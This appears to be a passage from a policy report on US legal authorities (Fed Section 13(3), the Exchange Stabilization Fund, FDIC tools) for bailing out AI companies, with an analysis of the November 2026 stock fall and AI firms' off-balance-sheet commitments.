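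Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, is the most powerful rescue tool that needs no new vote in Congress. It lets the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lend to borrowers other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and the Fed can create the money it lends. Until 2010 the borrower could be any individual, partnership or corporation. In 2008 and early 2009 the Fed used this power to help four firms individually. It opened an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG, lent $29 billion against troubled assets of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and agreed to share losses on assets of Citigroup and Bank of America, though it never completed the Bank of America deal.

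Congress ended such rescues of single firms with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The amended section, whose text the Federal Reserve publishes, now sets these conditions:

- The program must have "broad-based eligibility". A program to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy does not qualify.
- The Treasury secretary must approve it in advance.
- Borrowers may not be insolvent, and they must pledge enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses.
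- The purpose must be to supply cash to the financial system, not to aid a failing financial company.
- Within seven days the Fed must report the terms and the names of the borrowers to the banking committees of both chambers.

The Federal Reserve (2015) acknowledged in a November letter that it could no longer lend to aid a failing firm or keep one out of bankruptcy. The following month it adopted a rule stricter than the law in some respects. At least five borrowers must be eligible for a program, so officials cannot disguise help for one company by adding a second. The rule also excludes programs designed to save several specific companies. New lending stops after a year unless the Fed's board and the Treasury secretary renew the program. The statutory limits were still in the U.S. Code in May 2026.

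The ban on lending to insolvent borrowers is weaker than it sounds, because the law counts a borrower as insolvent only if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Fed's rule adds companies that have generally not paid their undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, and any others the Fed judges insolvent. Neither definition requires officials to compare a company's assets with its debts.

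Of the two invented companies with $5 billion due on Friday, Company A owns far more than it owes but lacks the cash, so it misses the payment and may fail the 90-day test. Company B owes $10 billion more than it owns, but it pays on time and passes. B could qualify while A does not, even though A is financially stronger, unless the Fed looked into B's accounts and chose to exclude it. B would have the best chance of avoiding that if the Fed acted quickly, since the Fed may rely on a signed statement from the chief executive. B's biggest obstacle would be finding good collateral that it had not already pledged.

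A program must also serve "an identifiable market or sector of the financial system". AI developers are not part of the financial system, so the Fed could hardly open a lending program just for them. But the corporate bond market is part of it, and the market for bonds backed by data centers arguably is too. In 2020 the Fed revived a program that lent to private investors who bought securities backed by car loans, student loans and equipment loans. Officials could try to create a similar program for data-center debt. They would have to show that they meant to revive a market rather than save particular owners, which would be hard in a market with only a few large borrowers.

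### How far a broad program can reach

The Fed's corporate bond programs of 2020 are the best guide to what it could do for AI companies under current law. That March, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Fed announced one program to buy new bonds directly from large companies and another to buy existing bonds from investors. A law review note by Seligson (2025) describes buying corporate bonds as a departure from earlier interventions, though the legal authority, Section 13(3), was the same.

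That section allows loans, not purchases, so the Fed used an intermediary. According to the New York Fed's *Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility* (2020), the New York Fed lent money to a separate legal entity created for the purpose, which bought the bonds and pledged them as collateral for the loan. The Treasury agreed to absorb the first losses. A table by the Congressional Research Service gives the two programs a combined limit of $750 billion, ten times the $75 billion that the Treasury set aside for losses from the CARES Act, Congress's pandemic relief law.

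Large technology companies were among the beneficiaries. Rugaber (2020) reported in *The Fed reveals which companies make its corporate-bonds shopping list* that the list had about 750 companies, including Apple, Walmart and ExxonMobil. By late June the Fed had bought bonds issued by 86 of them, including Microsoft. The Fed bought this hyperscaler's debt without finding that the company needed help, though few people would say that the government bailed out Microsoft in 2020.

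Borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere, but the Fed's regulation lets it rely on evidence about conditions in a whole market. If the bond market has stopped functioning, the Fed does not have to ask whether a particular company could still have found a lender. This largely resolves the apparent conflict between the rule and the Fed's support for Apple and Microsoft, which were among the safest borrowers in the world.

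The program could also buy bonds of some companies that had lost their investment-grade rating, the mark of a fairly safe borrower. According to the New York Fed's *FAQs*, the company had to have lost that rating after March 22, 2020, and its rating could not have fallen too far. The Fed also bought shares in bond funds, and *In rescue effort, Fed has broad stake in corporate America's fortunes* (Burns and Saphir, 2020) found that those funds held debt from several companies in bankruptcy. The Fed's purchases gave the bankrupt companies no new cash, but they did support the price of a basket that included those companies' bonds.

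BNN Bloomberg (2020) put actual purchases at $10.7 billion in early July, about 1.4 percent of the $750 billion limit, and no company had yet borrowed directly through the program. The announcement itself had much of the intended effect, because private investors bought bonds more readily once they knew that the Fed would support the market. Boeing, for example, had sought federal aid in March, then sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors at the end of April and said it no longer needed the aid. A broad program can therefore rescue a company that receives no public money and does not appear on any list of recipients.

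In December 2020, Congress passed a law that makes it harder to reopen the corporate bond programs, though how much harder is debatable. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the law prohibits using the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund to reopen them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* describes the same law as a ban on the Fed reopening them. If the law restricts only the Treasury's money, the Fed could buy bonds again and bear the risk itself, provided it was satisfied with the collateral. Under either description, the ban applies to the old programs, so officials would probably argue that a new program with different terms was lawful.

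### The Treasury's fund and new money from Congress

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in 1934 to steady the value of the dollar. The Treasury secretary can use it quickly and with few restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026). The secretary needs the president's approval but not Congress's, and Congress mostly learns of the fund's operations from reports afterward. In 2025 the Treasury used the fund to offer Argentina $20 billion in exchange for pesos, despite objections from some members of Congress. Argentina drew $2.5 billion and repaid it within two months.

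The Treasury first used the Exchange Stabilization Fund in a domestic financial crisis in September 2008, when investors were pulling their savings out of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are treated by many people like bank accounts. The Treasury guaranteed the money market funds and justified this as a way to protect the dollar. It collected $1.2 billion in fees and never had to pay a claim. Congress nevertheless barred it from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for such guarantees again. The ban covers only money market funds, so it would not stop a loan to a data-center owner. A Treasury secretary who made such a loan would still have to connect it to the Exchange Stabilization Fund's legal purpose, which refers to orderly exchange arrangements and stable exchange rates.

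The fund's size is the tighter limit. In February 2026 it held $23.5 billion in Treasury securities and $4.3 billion in foreign currencies and securities. The total is slightly less than the nearly $30 billion raised for Meta's Hyperion data center alone. The fund also held about $175 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset issued by the International Monetary Fund, which the Treasury could temporarily sell to the Fed for dollars. Even so, the fund would be more useful for covering the first losses on a Fed program than for rescuing a large company without other money.

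For anything bigger, the Treasury would need new money from Congress, which can also set aside the limits it wrote in 2010. In March 2020 Congress put $500 billion into the fund, mostly to support Fed programs. It also allowed direct loans, and the Treasury lent $21.1 billion to passenger and cargo airlines and $0.7 billion to businesses "critical to national security". Of the 35 loans, 12 had gone into default by February 2026. If Congress used that national-security phrase again, an AI developer with military contracts could make a strong case that it qualifies.

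### Banks, and who was protected at Silicon Valley Bank

The other two tools belong to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. They matter here because a bank that had lent too much to AI companies could fail if those companies failed.

Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023), the FDIC can guarantee the debts of solvent banks, their holding companies and their affiliates when credit markets freeze. In this part of the law, a company is solvent if its assets exceed its debts. Participants must cover any losses through fees. The FDIC cannot guarantee any debt until Congress passes a joint resolution approving the president's plan. The law limits Senate debate on the resolution to ten hours, so a minority could not block it by requiring the usual 60 votes to end debate. An AI developer could not take part unless it was affiliated with a bank.

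The *systemic-risk exception* does not require a vote of Congress. Normally, when a bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and must choose the cheapest way to deal with it. Depositors with more than the insured limit of $250,000 usually lose some money as a result. If the Treasury secretary finds that the cheapest way would seriously harm the economy or the financial system, the FDIC can spend more and then recover the cost from other banks.

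The FDIC used the exception in 2008 to guarantee part of a $306 billion portfolio at Citigroup, which stayed open. The FDIC could not do that now because the Dodd-Frank Act limited the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains. By then the bank has failed, and its shareholders will probably lose everything.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023 after its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Congressional Research Service reported that the bank had $151.6 billion in uninsured deposits. On March 12 the board of the FDIC (2023) voted unanimously to recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, agreed. The exception was also used for Signature Bank in New York. The government closed both banks and did not protect their shareholders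 and bondholders, but every depositor got all their money back.

The FDIC puts the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion, or about 7 percent of the uninsured deposits the two banks reported for 2022. So without the exception, these customers would have lost a small share of their money on average, though some might have waited months for part of the rest. Officials feared that even this would lead uninsured depositors at other banks to rush to withdraw their money. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the fear may have been justified, but also that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

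The banks were not bailed out, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that their uninsured depositors were. That is right by the definition used here, because a public guarantee spared a failed company's creditors a loss. It may not count as a bailout under Lucas's definition, because the FDIC charged the whole cost to 110 other banks. An AI company might likewise benefit from a rescue aimed at somebody else. If a developer had $2 billion in a bank that failed, regulators could use the exception to protect the entire deposit, however poor the developer's own prospects.

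### What is already illegal and what is still possible

The law already forbids several of the rescues that H.Res. 1642 opposes. The Fed may not lend to an AI company in bankruptcy or create a program to save a single one. The FDIC may not guarantee the bonds of an insolvent bank or of a developer with no ties to a bank. It also may no longer use the systemic-risk exception to assist an open bank. On these points, the House would be asking officials to obey existing law. That has some use because a future Congress could change the law, but it gives lenders no reason to revise their expectations.

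The measures officials can still take without a vote in Congress matter more. With the Treasury secretary's approval, the Fed can lend to or buy bonds from a broad group of companies that are not in bankruptcy. The Treasury can use the Exchange Stabilization Fund, and the FDIC can protect a failed bank's depositors. Departments can also place orders, make loans and sometimes buy shares with money that Congress has already approved for other purposes. The House text opposes rescuing insolvent firms, but most of these measures would reach AI companies before they were insolvent, or at least before anyone had established that they were.

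### Hard cases

When an OpenAI executive spoke of a government "backstop" in 2025, many people thought of help like a **federal loan guarantee for a data center**. Suppose a financially healthy builder wants to borrow $10 billion. Lenders would charge 9 percent, or 5 percent with a government guarantee, so the guarantee is worth $400 million a year. If the government charges the builder that much, there is no subsidy. If it charges $100 million a year, the builder gets a $300 million annual subsidy, but this isn't yet a bailout because the builder isn't failing.

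Now suppose the builder defaults and the data center is worth only $6 billion. The government pays the lenders $10 billion, takes the building and loses $4 billion that the lenders would otherwise have lost. This would be an insurance claim if the fee were fair, but with the low fee it is at least partly a bailout that the government agreed to years earlier. Lucas counts underpriced federal mortgage guarantees among the bailouts of 2008 for this reason, while conceding that they fall in a gray area. Members of Congress might not notice the subsidy when they approve the program, because federal budget rules make guarantees look cheaper than they are by including the losses that officials expect but leaving out the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk.

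In **a large advance order for computing**, the timing of the payment can matter as much as the price. If an agency needs $1 billion of computing a year and pays the market price as it receives the service, it is only a customer, even if its supplier is in trouble. If it pays $5 billion at the start for five years of service, it is also making a loan. A supplier that nobody else would lend to gets that loan without interest or collateral. If the supplier collapsed after a year, the agency would have paid for $4 billion of computing that it might never receive, and the supplier might already have used the money to repay other creditors. Such an order meets all three tests for a bailout, although it would appear in the budget as a purchase.

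**A tax credit** for building data centers is ordinarily a subsidy rather than a bailout, since healthy companies can claim it too. It is a poor way to save a failing company, which often has no taxable profit and so owes no tax for the credit to reduce. Congress could help such companies by making the credit payable in cash. It could also let them deduct this year's losses from earlier years' profits and collect a refund, as it did in 2020. If Congress allowed those refunds after an AI crash, they would go only to companies that had been profitable in earlier years, so developers that had never made a profit would get nothing. Block (2010), in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, argued that the federal budget should account openly for bailouts through the tax system because they are easy to overlook.

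**The government's stake in Intel** was less of a bailout than it appears. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker, just under 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. According to *Intel* (2025), an article on Investing.com, $5.7 billion of that was grant money the government had awarded but not yet paid, and the other $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips.

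Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, but it was still paying its debts, and WBHM's *The U.S. government is taking a stake in Intel* pointed out that the country faced no acute economic crisis. The deal's terms were mostly worse for Intel than its previous arrangement, because it gave up a tenth of its equity for money it had largely expected to receive as grants. The government also paid about $4 a share less than the market price. In return, Commerce dropped its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits. Existing shareholders were left with a smaller part of the company, so it is hard to find anyone the deal saved from a loss. The deal was an equity investment, and a very profitable one on paper. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reported that the stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026.

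The deal matters more as a precedent, because the administration converted grants that Congress had approved into shares without a new vote. Roytburg counted 30 such deals across four agencies and found that only one of them, which Congress created to invest abroad, had clear authority to own shares. The Council on Foreign Relations called the administration "on shaky ground". But a company that wants the money is unlikely to sue, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* observed in Intel's case. A 2026 Republican bill would remove much of the doubt by writing the practice into the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026).

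The government has since invested in industries closer to AI. By August 2026 it had announced investments of $2 billion in nine quantum-computing companies, $874 million in seven semiconductor companies and $150 million in xLight, which develops lasers for chipmaking. The Congressional Research Service lists these deals in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). It adds that President Trump had reportedly discussed stakes in private AI companies with the industry, but that no details were public as of July.

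None of this supports the claim that a bailout of the AI industry had already begun. Buying a stake in a healthy AI developer at a fair price would not be a bailout either, but it would give the government a reason to bail out the developer later, since the Treasury would lose money if the developer failed. A pending Senate bill, S. 4825, would give the government the same reason by making certain AI companies hand half their shares to a public fund.

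The hardest case is **a Fed program that buys bonds from all highly rated companies, hyperscalers included**. The Fed must charge a "penalty rate", which its rule defines as anything above the market rate in normal times. If a good company usually pays 5 percent, a panic pushes the rate to 11 percent, and the Fed charges 6.5 percent, the company pays more than usual but far less than anyone else would charge it that week. Lucas avoids using panic prices to measure a subsidy because they can be low for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. By that standard, a hyperscaler with large profits would be getting roughly the terms a working market would have given it, and the purchase would not be a bailout.

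A data-center owner that had lost its main customer might sell bonds to the same program at the same rate before the rating agencies downgraded it. No sensible lender would accept 6.5 percent from that company in any market. If the company used $2 billion from the Fed to pay off maturing bonds, the old bondholders would lose nothing and the Fed would bear the risk instead. The program would be a bailout for that company, and officials might not find out until the company defaulted.

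## The November stock fall and AI commitments that do not count as debt

Schiff took up bailouts during a month of heavy stock-market losses, which made an AI crash easier to imagine. But falling share prices rarely force a government to consider a rescue, because nobody has promised shareholders their money back. Unpaid debts are more dangerous, and in the same month central banks in the United States and Europe reported that the largest AI companies had committed to pay trillions of dollars that their accounts do not show as debt.

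### The stock fall

On Thursday, November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off* cites a *Financial Times* estimate that US shares lost $3.2 trillion that day. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens as AI data centre fears fuel worst US* (2026) reports a record loss of $2.9 trillion but counts only S&P 500 companies, so the two estimates are compatible.

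The selling reached Asia the next morning. Japan's main index fell about 6 percent. South Korea's fell more than 8 percent, triggering a 20-minute trading halt, before closing down 6 percent. Europe's Stoxx 600 lost only about 1 percent. US shares recovered a little that Friday, but the S&P 500 ended the week 2.7 percent lower.

News reports mostly attributed the fall to the election. Democrats had won Congress and the governorships of states where companies plan to build data centers, and investors feared new limits on the centers' use of power and water. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the US data-center capacity due to open in 2028. Investors already worried that AI spending would earn too little, and higher interest rates were straining smaller cloud companies that rely on borrowing.

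The pattern of losses fits the explanation journalists gave, although they tend to attribute a market fall to whatever happened just before it. SK hynix, a Korean company that makes memory chips for AI systems, lost 10.4 percent, far more than any broad index. European stocks fell little, and Europe has few large AI companies.

The best-known figure for the whole episode, a loss of nearly $9 trillion, is much less reliable. It comes from *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026), which Iran's state broadcaster published on Press TV on November 21. The summary also reports that US stocks had just had their worst week in more than 18 months, but gives neither a source for the $9 trillion nor the dates it covers. The total could cover that week alone or the whole period since November 5. Its size is plausible, since US shares alone lost about a third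 as much in a day, but it can't be treated as a measurement. AI also may not have caused the whole loss, because interest rates were rising and the war in Iran had pushed oil close to $100 a barrel.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn, along with worries about energy and government debt. The Bank found that trouble in one market had spread only a little to others. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the Bank considered share prices "stretched" on some measures even after the falls.

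### Why a lower share price does not make a company insolvent

A company's market value is neither cash it holds nor money it owes. If the shares of Company A in the earlier example lost half their value in an afternoon, the company would still own data centers worth $100 billion and owe $80 billion, and the bill due on Friday would not change.

A lower share price can still hurt a company that needs to raise money. Before the sell-off, Anthropic was preparing to sell up to $100 billion of shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Afterward, three prospective investors wanted a lower price, and one suggested about $1 trillion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Hürriyet Daily News. Selling $100 billion of shares would give the buyers about 7 percent of the company at the higher valuation and 10 percent at the lower one. The company would raise the same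 cash either way, but its existing owners would keep a smaller share. It would be more serious if nobody would buy the shares at any reasonable price, because a company that spends more than it earns must then borrow, cut back or run out of money.

Investors' debts matter too, because those who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when the price drops, which pushes prices down further. US hedge funds had more borrowed money in November than at any time since the Federal Reserve's records began in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告*, Fan's (樊, 2026) summary of the Fed's findings for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Households that feel poorer may also spend less. All this could cause a recession even if every AI company pays its lenders.

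### What the Fed counted

The Federal Reserve published its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report on November 13, with a new section on borrowing for data centers. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes the report's findings on seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together they had signed leases worth more than $1 trillion that had not yet begun, and they had more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

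These are *off-balance-sheet commitments*, binding promises to pay in future that accounting rules do not yet treat as debt. The three kinds work differently:

- In a **lease that has not begun**, a company agrees to rent a data center that a builder is still constructing. Under US accounting rules, the lease goes on the balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the building.
- Under a **take-or-pay contract**, a buyer must pay for chips, electricity or computing power whether or not it uses them.
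- With a **residual value guarantee**, a company promises to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date.

These commitments are not improper, and companies disclose most of them in the notes to their accounts. An airline that orders 50 planes has similar commitments. A company gets something in return when it pays rent or pays for an order, but it usually gets nothing useful when it pays out on a guarantee, because it has to pay only when somebody else has failed or an asset has lost its value.

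So the mix matters a good deal, and the Fed did not publish a full breakdown. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the small advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried to rebuild the total from the seven companies' own filings. It arrived at $3.18 trillion, made up of $1.14 trillion in leases, $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, and only $115 billion (about 4 percent) in guarantees for other companies. The largest single item was Alphabet's $707 billion commitment for supplies, energy and content. Content presumably includes video for YouTube, which would have little to do with building data centers.

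The rebuilt total is close to the Fed's, though the firm had to guess what Fed staff included under contracts and guarantees. On August 17, about seven weeks after the end of the period both counts cover, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-center campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. This nearly doubled the guarantees, to $220 billion.

The seven companies' ordinary debt is much smaller than these commitments. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, said in a speech on November 16 that this debt should pass $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by the middle of the year. The Fed described the commitments as undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, and warned against concluding from them that the companies' true debt is almost five times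 the official figure.

### Why $30 billion of rent is worth about $18 billion

*Undiscounted* means that the Fed counted a dollar due in 2041 the same as a dollar due tomorrow. For example, a 15-year lease at $2 billion a year adds $30 billion to the Fed's total.

A loan of $30 billion would be a far heavier burden, because the borrower would owe $30 billion now, plus interest. To compare the two, one has to ask how much money the company would need today to cover all its rent. If it can earn 7 percent a year, it needs $1.87 billion today for the first payment, due in a year, because $1.87 billion grows to $2 billion by then. For the last payment, 15 years away, it needs only $0.72 billion. The sum of all 15 amounts is the lease's *present value*:

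$2 billion × (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.07 ≈ $18.2 billion

If the data center opens in two years' time, every payment moves back two years and the present value drops to about $15.9 billion.

By the first calculation, the lease is worth about 61 percent of its face value. If all $1.14 trillion of the leases that Cape Fear Advisors found were like this one, they would be worth roughly $700 billion today. This is only an illustration, because actual leases differ in length and the right interest rate is debatable. But it suggests that the commitments are still large even after discounting reduces them considerably, since the leases alone could nearly double what the seven companies owe.

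### Why the central banks' totals should not be added together

Five days after the Fed published its figure, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a higher one of more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

| | Fed | Cape Fear Advisors | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $3 trillion | $3.18 trillion | Over $4 trillion |
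| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven | The same seven and Anthropic |
| What it includes | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | The same types, plus other backstops, taken from company filings | Total off-balance-sheet commitments, by a different method |
| Date | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |

The Fed's and the ECB's figures overlap, so adding them together to get $7 trillion would count most of the commitments twice. Microsoft's $329 billion of future leases, for instance, is probably in both figures.

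Even the ECB's figure alone may count some computing power more than once. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon and Alphabet, which are also in the ECB's sample. If Anthropic promises to pay Amazon $10 billion for computing, and Amazon promises a builder $8 billion in rent for the data center that will provide it, the commitments total $18 billion. But there is only one data center, and if Anthropic pays Amazon, Amazon can pay the builder. Such totals help show how far a failure could spread, but they greatly overstate what the companies as a group could lose.

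Both official counts also leave out OpenAI, data center builders and the smaller cloud companies, even though several of these are much more likely to fail than Microsoft.

### Who pays if the demand never comes

A hypothetical data center shows where the losses would fall. A builder spends $18 billion on it, using $3 billion of its own money and a $15 billion loan at 7 percent, repayable over 15 years. An AI company signs the lease described above, at $2 billion a year. The builder's loan payments are about $1.65 billion a year, so the rent covers them and leaves about $350 million.

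After four years, demand for AI is lower than expected and the tenant goes bankrupt. The builder still owes $12.3 billion. Other data centers are empty too, so the best new tenant it can find pays only $1 billion a year. The outcome then depends on whether anyone else had promised to pay.

**If there is no guarantor**, the new rent does not cover the loan and the builder defaults. The builder loses its stake, and the lender takes over the building. Eleven years of rent at $1 billion a year are worth about $7.5 billion, so the lender loses almost $5 billion, about 40 percent of what it was owed. It would lose more if the chips inside needed replacing.

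**If a chipmaker guaranteed the rent**, it pays the missing $1 billion a year and the lender loses nothing. A very profitable chipmaker can easily cover one such failure. But the slump that bankrupted the tenant will also have cut chip orders, so the chipmaker has to pay on its guarantees just as its income falls. The terms of a guarantee can limit how much it owes. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments, and it shrinks over 20 years.

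**If the tenant was a hyperscaler**, it probably does not go bankrupt. It pays $2 billion a year for space it barely uses, and its shareholders bear the loss. Some leases let the tenant leave early, but it may then owe money under a residual value guarantee. If the hyperscaler leaves after four years and had guaranteed that the building would then be worth $12 billion, but the building will fetch only $7.5 billion, it owes the $4.5 billion difference. It must pay that at once, instead of paying rent for another 11 years.

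Meta gave a guarantee of this kind for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. In a filing that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, Meta describes payments under the guarantee as "not probable" and so records no liability. That may well be the right judgment today. But the same judgment will apply to many data centers that all depend on demand for AI, so Meta and other companies could have to change it for all of them in the same quarter.

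Companies have sometimes taken on such losses without being forced to. Citigroup had set up investment vehicles outside its balance sheet before the 2008 crisis, and in December 2007 it took back $49 billion of their assets to prevent downgrades and forced sales, as Lichtenberg recalls. A hyperscaler that needed the same lenders for its next project might likewise rescue a builder it had no legal duty to help. The rescue would spare the public but weaken the hyperscaler.

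Of these parties, the lender without a guarantee is most likely to want the government's help. A bailout of "AI companies" could therefore turn out to be a bailout of the funds and insurers that lent to a little-known builder.

### Circular financing

Some of the demand for AI chips comes from companies that the chipmakers have funded. In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Nvidia, for example, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, all of which use its chips.

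Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit, and it owns shares that it values at $10 billion. But no outside customer has paid either company, and the chipmaker has $3 billion less cash than before, because it got back its own $10 billion and had to pay to make the chips.

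This can be a good investment, and it is not fraud. If the AI company finds paying customers, the shares may become worth far more than $10 billion. If it fails, the chipmaker has given away $3 billion worth of chips and must write off the shares. Meanwhile, investors may have taken the $10 billion in sales as proof that people want AI.

Puga and five ECB colleagues argue in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026) that such deals inflate the revenue both sides can expect. Rising valuations also add to reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and record increases in its valuation as "other income". A fall in its valuation would therefore lower the reported profits of these two much larger companies, even if neither had lost a customer or missed a payment.

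Lenders cannot easily tell how much demand would remain without the suppliers' money. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Zhang (张) reports in *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一* that officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that borrowers might also be pledging the same assets more than once. If two lenders each believe they can seize the same $5 billion of chips, at least one is wrong, and they may not find out until the borrower defaults.

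### How the losses could spread

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, up from $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Fed figures in Lichtenberg's article. This debt made up about 31 percent of all new investment-grade bonds from companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent. So a saver with an ordinary corporate bond fund is now lending to the AI industry, probably without having chosen to.

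Much of the riskier lending takes place elsewhere, usually to a separate company that borrows against future rent, as with Hyperion. In a March note, BIS officials Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov called this practice "shadow borrowing" and described how it ties the hyperscalers to investors outside banking, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Private credit funds and other large investors hold the debt, and banks give the borrowing companies credit lines.

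The Fed found that the riskiest parts of this debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to businesses and often raise money from small investors) and other private lenders. Each would pass on losses differently.

A bond fund usually lets investors withdraw any day, but it may need weeks to find a buyer for a data-center bond. If many investors leave at once, the manager sells whatever is easiest to sell, such as bonds of a healthy supermarket chain. The supermarket chain then pays more to borrow, although it has nothing to do with AI.

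Private credit funds can often limit withdrawals, which protects them from such forced sales but traps their investors. Fan reports that in November funds were already restricting withdrawals, more money was leaving than coming in, and business development companies had recently fallen in price. A fund in that position has little to lend, so a mid-sized manufacturer that depends on it could lose its credit.

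**Life insurers** are better suited to holding 15-year debt, because they owe most of their money decades from now and their customers cannot all leave at once. But the largest ones have unusually high leverage, meaning they hold a lot of assets for each dollar of their own capital. An insurer with $20 of assets for every dollar of capital would lose all its capital if its assets fell 5 percent. Long before that, its regulator would press it to sell risky assets or raise money.

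Banks are exposed both directly and through the other lenders. The Fed says the largest US bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to big technology firms, data-center builders and their borrowing companies, private credit funds and utilities. Exposure is the amount a bank has at stake, not a forecast of its loss, and much of the trillion is probably safe. A loan to Microsoft or to an electric utility with millions of household customers would still be repaid after an AI crash, and private credit funds also lend to dental chains and software companies. A 5 percent loss would be about $50 billion, which would be painful but small next to the more than $2 trillion of equity capital in the US banking system.

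An average also hides differences between banks, and a single bank could have lent mostly to the weakest builders. In his speech Barr warned that opacity makes sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." If lenders know that an insurer holds bad debt but not which one, they may avoid all insurers, and sound companies lose their credit along with the unsound one. Better disclosure would reduce this danger without public money, because lenders could avoid only the insurer with the bad debt.

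In September and October the Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms to name the main risks to the financial system. Twenty of them (87 percent) named AI, compared with 50 percent in the spring. The sample was small, and many respondents had AI-driven cyberattacks or high share prices in mind as well as debt.

### Cash flow, bank capital and other reasons for doubt

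Comparisons with 2008 are common. In June, according to Zhang, BIS officials wrote that a sudden repricing of risk, whether caused by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did. Puga and colleagues list similarities including debt outside the accounts, loans that last longer than the things they paid for, and credit ratings that bond investors may not believe. There is also good evidence against the comparison.

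The biggest borrowers are very profitable. The Fed noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. Microsoft or Alphabet could stop building data centers and pay its debts out of its other businesses, whereas subprime borrowers before 2008 often could not repay unless house prices kept rising. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024 because the companies now borrow much more, and it does not apply to AI developers that lose money or to small cloud companies with one or two large customers.

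Banks are also in better shape than before the last crisis. According to Fan's account of the Fed report, their regulatory capital was close to a record high in November, and pressure on their deposits was well below its 2022 peak. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from the spring, shows that banks' tangible common equity, a strict measure of capital, rose as a share of their assets. But banks still have large unrealized losses on bonds they bought and fixed-rate loans they made when interest rates were low, so they have less capital to absorb losses than the official figures show.

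European officials are fairly calm about direct losses. Vujčić wrote that euro-area banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI assets, although they could suffer through their links with funds and insurers. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* describes an ECB simulation of a "severe shock" to global private credit, in which direct losses in the euro area were "limited". These findings are less reassuring for the US, whose lenders financed far more of the boom, and a simulation of direct losses leaves out the panic selling that worries Barr.

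ECB President Lagarde (2026) told two members of the European Parliament on November 6 that investors had absorbed the technology companies' euro bonds smoothly. The bonds had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing and no significant effect on government bond yields. She said such borrowing was still at an early stage and would grow substantially.

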